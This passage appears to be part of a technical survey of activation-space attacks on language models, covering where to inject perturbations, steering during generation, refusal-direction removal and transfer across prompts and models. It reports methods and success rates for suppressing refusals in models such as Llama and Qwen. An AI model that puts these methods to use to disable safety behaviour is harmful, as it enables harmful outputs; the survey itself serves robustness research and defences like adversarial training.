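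In a separate experiment that bears more directly on the choice between positions, Fort perturbed the start of the prompt in Pythia-70M and put random tokens between the attack and the reply, so the attack could not affect the reply directly. The attack did not visibly weaken over the first 100 tokens. With 2,000 tokens in between, one perturbed position still controlled about eight output tokens. An optimised attack can therefore have a large effect through attention alone, at least when its size is not limited.

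Fort also compared perturbing activations with replacing tokens in Pythia-70M. The token attack changed the first tokens of a random 40-token prompt, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position in turn. It had to replace about 12 tokens to force one chosen output token and 33 to force four, or roughly eight input tokens per output token overall. Perturbing one activation vector controlled 24 output tokens, so the activation attack was about 200 times as strong per position.

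However, the token attack was more efficient per bit, needing 8.3 input bits per output bit, compared with 21.7 for the activation attack. Fort finds this unsurprising because the model learned to respond to tokens, not to arbitrary vectors. The comparison is rough because the model may not use all 16 bits of each entry, which would make the activation attack look less efficient than it is. The token search was also greedy, fixing one position before moving to the next, so a better search might have needed fewer tokens.

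### Trading positions against strength

A stronger vector at one position can sometimes replace a weaker one at many. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, derive a rule for how strong it has to be. Suppose someone adds λr, a steering direction r multiplied by a strength λ, at every position in a set S. To get about the same attention output from position j alone, the strength there should be

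β* = λ · Σ aᵢ / aⱼ, summing over i in S

where aᵢ is the attention weight of position i before steering. Since a change to a value moves the head's output in proportion to the attention weight, steering all of S changes the output by λWr · Σaᵢ, where W is the matrix that produces values. Steering only position j at strength β changes it by aⱼβWr, and setting the two equal gives the rule.

If k positions have equal attention weights, steering only one of them requires a strength of kλ to match steering all of them at λ. With two positions weighted 1/4 and 3/4, steering only the first requires 4λ, while steering only the second requires about 1.33λ. The required strength therefore depends more on how much attention the chosen position receives than on the number of positions.

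The rule also explains why spreading a perturbation across positions can use less of a joint norm budget. Adding the same vector of length 1 at each of 64 equally weighted positions gives a joint norm of 8. Producing the same effect from only one of those positions takes a vector of length 64. If one position receives nearly all the attention, spreading the perturbation barely reduces the norm needed.

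Zhu and Zhu assume that everything except the steering stays fixed, including the other tokens' representations and the query, and they analyze only one attention head in one layer. In a running model, each head has its own weights and so its own β*, and steering in one layer changes the queries, keys and values in the next. The rule also leaves out the direct effect of βr on the prediction of the first reply token when j is the final prompt position, which occurs however little attention that position gets.

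Even with everything else fixed, the match is exact only if steering leaves the attention weights alone. Adding r also shifts the keys. If c is the change in a position's attention score from adding r once, the error is at most

(|c|/4) · [ D(|λ| + |β|) + (λ² + β²)‖Wr‖ ]

where D is the largest distance between any two of the original values. The β² term makes the guarantee weak when one position has to replace many. Replacing 128 equally weighted positions steered at 0.1 requires a strength of 12.8, so β² is 164 while λ² is 0.01. With c = 0.1, steering the single position multiplies its weight, before the softmax normalises it, by about 3.6. With c = −0.1, the weight falls to 28 per cent of its original value, and the vector drives away the attention that was meant to spread it.

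Zhu and Zhu tested the rule in the actual attention computation of OLMo 3 7B on 100 harmful requests. They compared steering 128 positions at strength 0.1 with steering one position at various strengths, and the attention outputs differed least, on average, when the single position's strength was β*. The 128 positions ran from the final prompt token into the reply, so the test supports the formula but doesn't compare sets of prompt positions. They warn that matching the attention output doesn't identify the best strength for changing behaviour, and they tuned strengths separately when they compared brief with continuous steering.

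### How much steering the model tolerates

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a difference-of-averages vector to the residual stream. For each position set, they set the maximum strength at the smallest multiple of the vector that produced corrupted or incoherent text in most cases.

| Model | All prompt tokens | Last prompt token only |
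|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 5 | 50 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 5 | 80 |

The last token alone could therefore take a vector 10 to 16 times as strong. These ceilings are rough experimental settings. They are round numbers, the replies were at most 32 tokens long, and each model has only one ceiling per position set, even though the researchers steered at two layers.

The ceilings still show that comparing the two position sets at equal per-position strength can be misleading. If researchers steered both at strengths up to 5, they would push the all-prompt version to the point of incoherence but use only a tenth or a sixteenth of the last token's range. They might then conclude that the last position is a poor place to intervene.

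Measured by joint norm, the last-token ceiling can be larger than the ceiling for every prompt position. Adding 5 copies of the vector at each of 25 prompt tokens gives a joint norm of 25 times the vector's length, compared with 50 times for the last token alone in Gemma and 80 times in Llama. The joint norms become equal at 100 prompt tokens for Gemma and 256 for Llama. The ceilings only mark where the text breaks down, so they don't measure which set of positions changes behaviour more before that point.

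The perturbation's strength can vary by position with either set of positions. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) finds that a real instruction in the prompt can change the activations strongly at some positions and hardly at all at others, and proposes a separate steering strength for each token. PGD can already vary the strength because it chooses a separate δᵢ for each position, unlike a steering vector added equally at every position.

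*Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* argues for steering every position, including those in the reply, because it treats a steering vector as a small addition to the model's weights, which apply at every position. Steering every position is a sensible default for permanently modifying a model, but the analogy to weights doesn't show that all positions are equally useful to an attacker.

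### Why targeted LAT perturbs only the prompt

In targeted LAT, the attacker fits δ to the unwanted reply ỹ, and the model then learns to give the safe reply y with the same δ in place. The prompt tokens stay the same, but the two replies contain different tokens and usually differ in length. A vector fitted to the fifth token of ỹ would be added to an unrelated token of y. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore perturb only the prompt positions.

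Their choice therefore follows from the training method, not from a finding that prompt positions are more vulnerable. The problem doesn't arise in an untargeted attack, because the attacker and the model use the same reply.

Leaving the reply unperturbed probably has another advantage. During training, the model receives the whole reply as text and predicts each token from the one before it. If the attacker could perturb those positions, it could directly change every prediction and force out ỹ one token at a time, regardless of how the model interpreted the request. An attacker limited to the prompt can directly change only the prediction of the first reply token, and has to influence the rest through attention.

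Training on prompt perturbations can still help against attacks on the reply. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer and lets the model continue. These attacks succeeded 48.8 per cent of the time against Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusal training reduced this to 13.5 per cent, and adding LAT and attacks on the word embeddings reduced it to 6.8 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues added both at once for this model, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from LAT.

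### Template tokens

"The last prompt token" can mean the last token of the user's request or the last template token before the reply. In LLaDA-8B-Instruct's chat template, for example, the two are seven positions apart, so a paper that reports perturbing "the last token" should specify which one.

The template tokens after the request never change, so in a causal model any difference between their activations on harmful and harmless requests must have come from the request through attention. This makes them convenient for building steering vectors, because averaging over prompts always compares the same token in the same role. It also means the final position holds a summary the model has already assembled, which an attacker can change without altering the words it came from. However, reply tokens can still attend to those words, so the original request may influence the reply again later.

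Reasoning models write out their reasoning before the answer, so the final prompt position is further from the decision. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracks how strongly a model's activations predict refusal. In poorly aligned reasoning models, this signal dropped sharply at the fixed template tokens that close the reasoning. These tokens have to collect information from the earlier reasoning through attention. Removing a set of attention heads raised the refusal signal there and reduced attack success rates to below 10 per cent.

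When a model reasons before answering, an injection at the final prompt position directly affects the first token of the reasoning, but it can affect the answer only through attention or by changing the reasoning text. The equivalent position for the answer is the last closing token of the reasoning, which isn't part of the prompt.

Results for one template token may not carry over to another model family. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) studies models that became less safe after learning to imitate another model's outputs. Removing individual parts of the chat template changed how often harmful requests succeeded, but no single token consistently explained the loss of safety across three model families.

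### The first token

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the norm of the first token's residual stream grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first few layers. Many attention heads in the middle layers then give that token most of their weight. Its value vectors are close to zero, so a head with nothing useful to contribute can attend to it and add almost nothing. The norms even out again in the last layers.

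A perturbation of ordinary size at the first token therefore has almost no effect in the middle layers. A δ of length 5 turns a stream of norm 50 by 5.7 degrees, but one of norm 50,000 by only 0.006 degrees. With a fixed ε, an attack on "all prompt positions" is effectively an attack on all positions except the first.

Scaling ε to the size of the stream causes the opposite problem. If each position's budget is 10 per cent of its own norm, the first token gets a δ of length 5,000 while the others get 5. If every position shares one budget, the median norm is a much safer basis for it than the average, which the first token inflates. In a 64-token prompt where the first token has norm 50,000 and the rest have norm 50, the average is about 830 and the median is 50.

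The first token also distorts the rule for trading positions against strength. Suppose a head gives the first token 80 per cent of its attention, the final prompt token 2 per cent and the other prompt tokens 18 per cent. To replace steering at every prompt position with steering at the final one, the rule gives β* = (100/2)λ = 50λ. But the derivation ignores normalisation, after which λr has almost no effect at the first token. Excluding that token reduces the required strength to (20/2)λ = 10λ.

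The first token may be a much better target before its norm has grown. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first layer's MLP output at that token in Llama-3-8B, the token's norm stayed within twice that of the other tokens, and the share of heads concentrating on it fell from at least 85 per cent to zero. An attack early enough to prevent the growth could in principle change attention throughout the model. But this experiment removed a whole MLP output, so it doesn't show how large an added δ would have to be to prevent the growth.

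Fort always perturbed the first tokens, directly after the embedding layer, before the norm grows. Fort describes the choice of position as arbitrary, but an attack on the first token may be unusually effective, so the same attack in the middle of a prompt might produce a different κ.

### Diffusion language models

Much of the difference between positions comes from the causal mask, and models without one, such as masked diffusion language models, behave differently. These models start with a reply made entirely of blanks and fill them in over several steps. At each step, every token can attend to every other token, including later ones. The model predicts each reply token at that token's own position, so the final prompt position affects the output only through attention.

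Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, used this difference to test where a refusal direction can come from. They took the difference between the average for harmful requests and the average for harmless ones, once using the template tokens before the request and once using those after it. They then removed each resulting direction from the residual stream at every position, layer and step. The table gives the percentage of replies to 100 harmful requests that a safety classifier rated safe.

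| Model | No steering | Direction from before the request | Direction from after the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 99 | 19 | 16 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 100 | 20 | 19 |
| MMaDA-8B-MixCoT | 50 | 25 | 31 |

The two sources worked about equally well. In a causal model, the tokens before the request can't attend to it, so with the same template their activations are identical for harmful and harmless requests. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one at those positions would give zero.

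The table compares the positions that supplied the direction, not those that Shnaidman and colleagues changed. In a further test on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, they removed the direction from the prompt, the reply, or both. Removing it from only the prompt clearly reduced refusals, while removing it from only the reply had little or no effect. Removing it from both worked best. So in this model, intervening at the reply positions was less effective even though they have a direct route to the output, probably because attention still gave the reply tokens access to the unaltered request at every step.

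## Continuing the perturbation while the model writes

Each new reply token gives an attacker another position to perturb. Perturbing all of them can strengthen an attack, but a short injection can also change a whole reply, because its effects remain in the cache and in the text. The experiments on this question used random vectors, single gradient steps and steering vectors, but none used PGD on the reply.

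### Three channels

Suppose an attacker adds δ to the residual stream after layer 10, at the final prompt position and then at every reply token. When the model computes its 30th token, the attack can affect it through three channels:

- renewed injection, because the attacker adds δ at the current position too
- altered cached states, because the keys and values of the earlier perturbed positions have changed in layers 11 and above
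- the words already written, because the model may now be continuing a different text

If the attacker stops injecting the perturbation after the fifth token, the altered cache and the changed words remain. If someone then rebuilds the cache from the text, only the changed words remain. The perturbation can affect layers 1 to 10 only through those words, because these layers come before the injection point.

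A gradient search can't directly optimise the effect of the words the model writes, because choosing a token is a discrete step. PGD normally scores an attack on a fixed target reply and feeds the model each token of that reply, regardless of what the model would have written. In real generation, one wrong early token can make the reply diverge from the target, and a few right ones make the rest of the target easier to produce.

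### From a small change to a different text

The cache can carry a perturbation for some time before any word changes. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, added tiny random vectors to the prompt embeddings of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that always chose the most likely token. In about 90 per cent of cases, the perturbed and unperturbed runs began with identical text, and their activations sometimes moved closer together. The texts diverged quickly after the first token that differed.

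The experiment also limited how far back the model could attend. With a medium-sized window, the perturbed prompt fell outside the window before any token had changed, and the two runs never diverged. With a large window, the prompt stayed inside and the runs eventually diverged. These perturbations were about as small as the rounding errors in the model's arithmetic, so the experiment shows how sensitive the generated text is, not how well an attacker can control it.

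Within a single pass, the perturbation grew rapidly over the first few layers, levelled off in the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. Jaca and colleagues found the same pattern in Phi-4-mini. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports an apparently opposite result for an injected steering vector. Over the layers after the injection, the direction of the perturbed stream moved back towards its unperturbed value, and the part of the change along the injected vector decayed exponentially.

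The two results are compatible. Because the residual stream grows with depth, its direction can recover even if the change doesn't shrink. Decay along the injected vector is a stronger sign of recovery. The skip connection would otherwise carry that vector forward unaltered, so later blocks must be opposing it, though their other responses can still grow. If the original push fades in this way, adding it again at each new token replaces what the later layers have removed.

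### How much the cache and the words carry

A researcher can measure the effect of the cache alone by running the same text through the model with and without the injection. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, did this with a vector that makes Qwen3-1.7B less likely to double-check its work. The method adds the vector to the residual stream at the paragraph breaks in the model's reasoning, scaled to the same norm as the stream. Vitenko replayed 789 steered answers (1.93 million tokens) and compared the probability of each token in the two runs.

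For tokens right after a steered break, the probability typically changed by a factor of 793. The injection could affect all other tokens only through the cache, and their median probability ratio was 1.00, with 99.1 per cent of ratios between 0.8 and 1.2. The steering still worked throughout long answers. In a related test, 46.8 per cent of the 31st to 50th paragraphs began with an expression of doubt when the model wasn't steered, and none did when it was. The lasting effect evidently came mostly from repeating the injection.

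This is good evidence that the cache mattered little for this vector, but not that it matters little in general. The vector was built to change what comes right after a paragraph break, and it affected only about one position in a hundred. A perturbation designed to act through the cache can have a much larger effect. Belitsky and colleagues edited the cache once, after prefill, which avoids the compounding of repeated injections at the edited position. This single edit nearly doubled the length of one model's replies.

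Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, measured how the written reasoning affects the model's answer. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B 100 harmful requests, all of which it normally refuses after writing out its reasoning. They then steered the model away from refusal at every token position and varied the reasoning that came before the answer.

| Steering during the answer | Reasoning before the answer | Compliance |
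|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| No | Written under steering | 48% |
| Yes | Written under steering | 94% |

When the model's reasoning had been written under steering but the steering was no longer applied, it complied 48 per cent of the time. Continuing to steer raised this to 94 per cent. Steering with the original reasoning produced compliance 39 per cent of the time, so if steering and altered reasoning acted independently, together they would produce it only 68 per cent of the time. The original reasoning probably weakened the effect of steering, since removing that reasoning raised compliance from 39 to 70 per cent.

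The results cover one model, and compliance varied with the layer that Yang and colleagues steered. Their automatic classifier agreed with human labels on 86 per cent of 50 test replies. These limits make the exact percentages uncertain, but they cannot easily explain the large gaps between conditions.

### The Activation Steering Attack

In *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (2026), Gu, Huang and colleagues tested perturbations during generation on 12 open models. Their Activation Steering Attack adds a vector to the activations of one layer at each generation step. They used the first 100 prompts of AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and attacked every layer separately, for a total of 43,200 attacks. Another language model, QwQ-32B, judged whether each reply was harmful. Its instructions were to count irrelevant or nonsensical replies as safe, so gibberish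 shouldn't raise the success rate.

In the main version, δ is random. Each entry comes from a normal distribution, and the attack then rescales the vector to match the activation h:

δ′ = μ(h) + σ(h) · (δ − μ(δ)) / σ(δ)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a vector's entries. A vector with d entries has squared length d(μ² + σ²), so δ′ has the same length as h. The budget is therefore 100 per cent of the activation's norm. A random vector of that length is nearly at right angles to h, so adding it turns h by about 45 degrees. Such perturbations are large compared with the 10 per cent budgets in earlier examples, although Gu and colleagues call them minor.

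The rescaling kept Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's replies coherent. Without it, their average perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, rose from about 890 to 620,000; with it, perplexity was about 700. A raw random vector with 4,096 entries has a length of about 64 at every layer, which may be far longer than the residual stream vectors in Llama's early layers.

The table gives the attack success rates for the five chat models in the main comparison.

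| Model | Layers | No perturbation | Most vulnerable layer | Any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28 | 12% | 47% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 11% | 43% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 18% | 42% | 92% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 40 | 6% | 23% | 52% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 80 | 11% | 33% | 77% |

The last column counts a prompt as broken if the attack worked at even one layer, which gives the attacker 32 attempts per prompt on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If the attempts were independent and each had only an 8 per cent chance of success, 93 per cent of prompts would break at least once. The real attempts were not independent, because a prompt that broke at one layer tended to break at others, so the attack must have succeeded more than 8 per cent of the time at a typical layer. Still, the 92 per cent is the success rate for an attacker who can try every layer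 and keep the best reply, and it overstates how often a single injection works.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. The judge, QwQ-32B, agreed with human labels on 79 per cent of 100 replies. If it wrongly marked 8 per cent of safe replies as harmful, independently each time, then 93 per cent of prompts would appear broken across 32 layers even if the attack never worked. The unperturbed rate gives it only one chance per prompt to make that mistake. The any-layer figures are also hard to compare between models, because the 70B model allows 80 attempts and the smallest models allow 28.

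The figure for the most vulnerable layer better indicates the effect of a single injection, but it is also a maximum chosen on the same 100 prompts. It depends heavily on the random vector. Three random seeds gave 42, 56 and 65 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the main results use the seed that gave 42. The most vulnerable layer also differed between models and changed when the researchers trained a model against the attack.

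A large random vector doesn't change every behaviour so easily. Vitenko added one with the same norm as the residual stream at every paragraph break, and the model expressed doubt roughly as often as before. But that test perturbed only a few per cent of tokens, and doubt may be harder to disrupt than refusal.

### Direction or repetition?

Gu and colleagues also tried a vector based on one gradient step. They computed the gradient of the loss on a harmful opening, kept only the sign of each entry, and rescaled the result to the length of the activation. The published formula adds this gradient, which should make the opening less likely, so the code presumably subtracts it. The success rate at the most vulnerable layer rose from 41 to 82 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 45 to 74 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, but fell from 69 to 64 per cent in the Llama base model.

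A single step as large as the activation itself goes far beyond the region where the gradient is accurate, so PGD would probably do better at the same budget.

The published algorithm applies the gradient vector only at the final prompt position. If the experiments followed the algorithm, a single injection of that vector did about twice as well in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as random injections throughout the reply, so direction mattered more than repetition.

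Success rates rose as Gu and colleagues increased the reply from 20 to 100 tokens, which they interpret as the perturbations accumulating. A longer reply does contain more perturbed steps, and so a larger joint norm, but it also gives the model more room to write something the judge will classify as harmful. The result is therefore weaker evidence that repetition helps than it seems. A researcher could separate the two effects by fixing the length at 100 tokens and perturbing the first 20, the first 50 or all of them.

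They also found that the next-token probabilities moved further from those of the clean run over the first 20 tokens. Part of that growth may come from the text already written, because once the model has written different words, its probabilities would diverge from the clean run's even if the injection stopped.

Gu and colleagues report that the attack combines well with GCG, the search for adversarial suffixes, but their results give little reason to think that GCG added much. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding the activation attack to GCG raised success from 14 to 93 per cent, counting success at any layer, but the activation attack alone had already reached 92 per cent by that measure. In four of the six models, the combination did worse than the activation attack alone had done in the main results, though the settings may have differed between the two experiments.

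### Stopping after one or five tokens

Zhu and Zhu, whose rule for trading positions against strength appeared earlier, also tested how long steering has to continue. Their Prefix Steering adds a vector at the final prompt position, then either stops there or continues for four more tokens. They compared it with steering every token of the reply, in two Qwen3 and two OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Three of the five tasks were to make replies safe, positive or polite, and the other two were to put the final answer to a maths problem in a box or in plain text. They measured general ability by accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, or on the maths problems.

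Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of continuous steering and preserved more of the model's general ability. On OLMo 3 7B, longer steering made replies only modestly safer and reduced accuracy more. Continuous steering affected behaviour more strongly in some settings, so an attacker who doesn't care about general ability might still prefer it.

Zhu and Zhu tuned the strength separately for each duration, but they tried only 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average norm of the stream. The best strength for continuous steering could easily lie between two of these values, which would make continuous steering look more damaging than it has to be.

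Short steering also has a much smaller joint norm at the same strength. Adding a vector of length ε at the final prompt position and at 512 reply tokens gives a joint norm of about 23ε, compared with 2.2ε for five positions and ε for one. An attacker with a limit on the joint norm could therefore inject a much stronger vector at a single position.

In the formatting tasks, the model reasoned before answering, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and an injection at the start still influenced the format of the answer. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that they can't tell from their experiments whether altered activations or the generated words carried the effect that far.

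Vitenko's steering had to be renewed at every paragraph because the model could start double-checking again each time. By contrast, the first few words of a response often determine whether the model refuses. How long an injection needs to last probably depends on whether the behavior is determined once or repeatedly as the model writes.

### From steering towards refusal to attacking it

The safety task steered models towards refusing, which their safety training had already taught them to do. Once a model has written "Sorry", it is likely to continue with an ordinary refusal. An attacker has to keep the model complying while it can still attend to the harmful request, so success with one token on the safety task doesn't establish that one token is enough for an attack.

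Short attacks might work, since the prefilling attacks described earlier often succeeded even though they control only the opening of the reply. An injection that produced a similar opening could presumably stop there and have a similar effect.

But the opening of a reply doesn't always determine the rest. Tian et al. (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, first confirmed that steering can suppress refusals, raising attack success in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct from about 10 to 63 per cent on 30 requests. They then tested how well an initial preference for refusing predicts the full reply. Among 68 requests where that preference scored between 0.6 and 0.9, 52 still led to harmful text. If a reply can turn from refusal to compliance, it can presumably turn from compliance to refusal, and an attack that stops early can't prevent that.

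Reasoning models have more chances to go back to refusing. When Yang and colleagues steered a model during its reasoning but stopped before its answer, about half of the effect disappeared.

The plain-text formatting task is the closest of Zhu and Zhu's tests to an attack, because steering had to override the models' apparent tendency to put answers in a box. It did so better than a written instruction. This makes short attacks more plausible, although a formatting habit may be much easier to override than safety training. A direct test would fit PGD perturbations to the final prompt position, to the first five positions and to the whole reply, and compare them under both a per-position and a joint budget.

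### Choosing which tokens to perturb

An attacker who keeps perturbing the model during its reply doesn't have to perturb every token. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to make their text less toxic, more fearful or sadder. They kept the vector, layer, strength and share of generated tokens steered the same, and varied only which tokens they steered.

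They proposed two rules for choosing which tokens to steer. The first steers the tokens whose activations are least aligned with the desired direction. The second also keeps a record of recent tokens and steers more often when the text has been off target for a while. At the smallest budgets, these rules changed behaviour two to three times as much as choosing tokens at random or choosing those where the model was most uncertain. On the two emotion tasks, the second rule achieved 89 to 92 per cent of the effect of steering every token while steering only about half of them.

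Selective steering also did less damage to the text. When Gemma followed ordinary instructions, steering every token against toxicity raised perplexity from 23.0 to 41.2. Steering a random half raised it to 30.2, and steering the half chosen by the rule with a memory raised it only to 23.9.

Steering the same number of tokens doesn't guarantee the same amount of perturbation, however. After adding the vector, Eshraghi and colleagues restored the activation's original length and limited how far it could point along the target direction. These corrections probably shrink the change at tokens that are already well aligned with that direction, so random selection may waste some of its steered tokens. An attack without the corrections would not have this problem. Reporting the joint norm of the actual changes would show how much of the advantage comes from timing.

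The same idea should still help an attacker. PGD with a joint budget can already concentrate on the most useful positions in a fixed target reply, but those positions may no longer be the most useful once the model writes something else. A rule based on the current activation can adjust to the new text with one dot product per token, whereas recomputing the gradient would require another backward pass at every step.

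## What carries over to other prompts, models and text attacks

PGD usually fits δ to one prompt, at one site, in one model, but the same δ might also work on another prompt, at another site or layer, or in another model. A model trained to withstand activation attacks might also withstand text attacks. Robustness to text attacks has been measured most, because it is the purpose of LAT. Claims about how the injection site affects the reuse of δ are mostly inferred from the transformer's structure, and many still need testing.

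### Other prompts

A PGD attack on all prompt positions produces one vector per token, each fitted to a particular word in a particular position. If the attacker optimizes the vectors on a 20-token prompt and then applies them to a 30-token one, ten positions have no vector and most of the others hold different words. Aligning the prompts at the end would at least match the template tokens, but PGD optimized their vectors jointly with the ones that no longer fit.

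A single vector is easier to reuse. The attacker can add it at every position of a prompt of any length, or only at the final position, where the token is usually the same. In the key-value cache, a value edit can move to another position unchanged. A key edit must be rotated again for its new position, and it helps only if the new prompt's queries point in a similar direction to the original prompt's. These points are deduced from how the attacks work, not from measurements.

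Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, search for vectors that work on many prompts at once. They add each vector at every token position in an early layer and record how far the residual stream moves in a later layer. If zᵢ is that movement for prompt i, the average over N prompts is c = (1/N) Σ zᵢ, and

‖c‖² = (1/N²) · [ Σ ‖zᵢ‖² + 2 Σ zᵢ·zⱼ ], with the second sum over pairs i < j

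With 100 prompts and movements of length 1, c has length 1 if all the movements point the same way, but only 0.1 if they are at right angles to each other. Maximising the length of c therefore favours vectors with a consistent effect across prompts. Chen and colleagues optimise a set of vectors together, and their objective also rewards the vectors for having different effects. Although the objective does not refer to harmful replies, the search turned random vectors that rarely broke refusals into effective attacks. A given vector also tended to produce the same style of reply, such as role-play or code, on different prompts.

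Agreement between prompts also predicts how well steering vectors work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering was more successful when the activation differences for individual training examples pointed more closely along the final vector. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) reused an optimised vector across languages and found that it transferred better between languages that the model represents similarly.

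Gu and colleagues report that their random-vector attack performs comparably across subject areas and languages, but the gains are uneven. At the most vulnerable layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack raised the success rate from 18 to 42 per cent on AdvBench, from 45.7 to 59.0 per cent on AgentHarm (a set of harmful tasks for AI agents), and only from 31.5 to 36.2 per cent on Arabic requests. The results are similar mainly when success at any layer counts, in which case the rate is 97 to 100 per cent on all the additional datasets.

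### Other sites and layers

Some edits at one site can be converted exactly into edits at another. For example, an attention head's output matrix converts any edit to that head's output into an edit to the residual stream. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses this conversion to build what it calls function vectors. It selects the heads that most help a model infer a task from examples, averages their outputs over 45 prompts at the final prompt position, and projects the result into the residual stream.

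A researcher can also calculate what a change in the stream does to the cache. Adding δ at a layer's entry changes the cached value there by

W · [ Norm(h + δ) − Norm(h) ]

where W is the matrix that produces values. The key changes by the same formula with its own matrix, followed by the rotation. Writing these changes into the cache reproduces the effect of δ on later tokens in that layer only, because the cached vectors in the layers above need edits of their own. Moving an edit from one head to another has no such justification. Each set of keys and values comes from its own learned matrices, so the same 128 numbers can mean something unrelated in the next head.

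Residual-stream directions are easier to reuse at other layers because the skip connections give all layers the same coordinates. Layers may still respond differently to the same direction, and a later layer may need a larger δ.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, provide some evidence that a direction computed at one layer is also useful at others. They took a difference of average activations at the last token in layer 14 of Llama-2-7B-chat and scaled it to length one to get a refusal direction r. They then removed r from the residual stream at every layer and position by replacing each activation x with x − r(r·x). The model refused only 20 per cent of 520 harmful requests. Because they changed all the layers at once, the experiment doesn't show how well the direction would work at any single layer other than 14.

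### Where a steering vector comes from

A steering vector can fail at a new site or position because it was built from the wrong activations. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three instruction-tuned models by keeping the injection method fixed and varying the text and token positions used to build the vector. The tasks were to make a model mention a given thing, adopt a style, refuse, or write readable nonsense. The table gives the average success rate.

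| Source text | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The worst source for the vector was a common one, the average over an answer that already showed the desired behaviour. The best was the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour. Ye and colleagues conclude that a useful vector captures what the model is about to do rather than what it has just written. Prompts that stopped just before the behaviour would appear worked even better in all three models.

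The vectors were injected only while the model was generating its reply, so the experiment measured how well a direction taken from the final prompt position carried over to reply positions, and it did carry over. The ranking of sources varied, though. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaging over the prompt and answer did slightly better than using the last prompt token, at 52.7 against 50.6 per cent. Each figure is the best from a search over layers and strengths, so it shows what a source can achieve after tuning rather than on a first attempt.

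A direction that predicts a behaviour well may be a poor one for causing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared directions ranging from a trained classifier's to a plain difference of averages. The best directions for steering were closer to the difference of averages than the best ones for prediction were. Anyone who uses steering vectors to compare injection sites should therefore choose the method of finding the vector separately at each site. Otherwise, the comparison may mostly measure how well one method suits each site.

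### Other models

A text attack can move to another model without conversion because every language model takes text as input. Activations have no common format. Two separately trained models may have residual streams of different widths, and even when the widths match, the 500th entry in one does not correspond to the 500th entry in the other.

The usual remedy is to fit a linear map M that turns model A's activations into estimates of model B's, and then to add Mδ to B. A classifier's direction needs a different conversion. Suppose w·x measures some property of an activation x in model A, and K turns B's activations into A's. The same measurement on an activation y in B is

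w · (Ky) = (Kᵀw) · y

so the direction to use in B is Kᵀw. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* makes this distinction when it moves classifiers and steering vectors between models. It matters for PGD as well, because by the same algebra a gradient converts like a classifier's direction while δ itself converts like a steering vector. The two conversions agree if the map is a pure rotation.

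*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) concludes that language and vision models approximately agree up to a rotation. It tests whether one model's vectors can control another by fitting the rotation on some concepts and applying it to others that share no word stems with them. Its controls include random directions and a rotation fitted to wrongly paired concepts, which would show whether any such rotation works.

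*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) tested steering vectors moved between a smaller and a larger Gemma 2 model. On average, the vectors made the receiving model answer in a chosen language without being told to. They worked well for some languages but not others, and tended to work better for more common ones. Steering towards a general output format was less effective.

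Transfer between versions of one model doesn't require mapping one version's activations to the other's, because fine-tuning starts from the same activation space. Abbas and colleagues trained one version of Llama-2-7B-chat against perturbed word embeddings and another against perturbations of the residual stream at layer 4. The refusal direction from the layer-4 version was the most effective in both new versions and the original. Loos and Eberle's cache transplants also worked between a fine-tuned model and its original.

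None of these experiments compares injection sites. Judging by their structure, cached keys and values would probably be the hardest to transfer between separately trained models, because each set needs its own map and the models may differ in the number of heads and in how fast their keys rotate.

### From activation attacks to text attacks

Training a model against perturbed activations could also protect it against text attacks if the perturbations cover the changes those attacks make to the activations. In a simplified model where the embedding is a matrix W, changing the input by Δ changes the embedding by WΔ. The length of this change is at most σ‖Δ‖, where σ is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. A model that withstands every embedding change of length up to ε therefore withstands every input change of length up to ε/σ.

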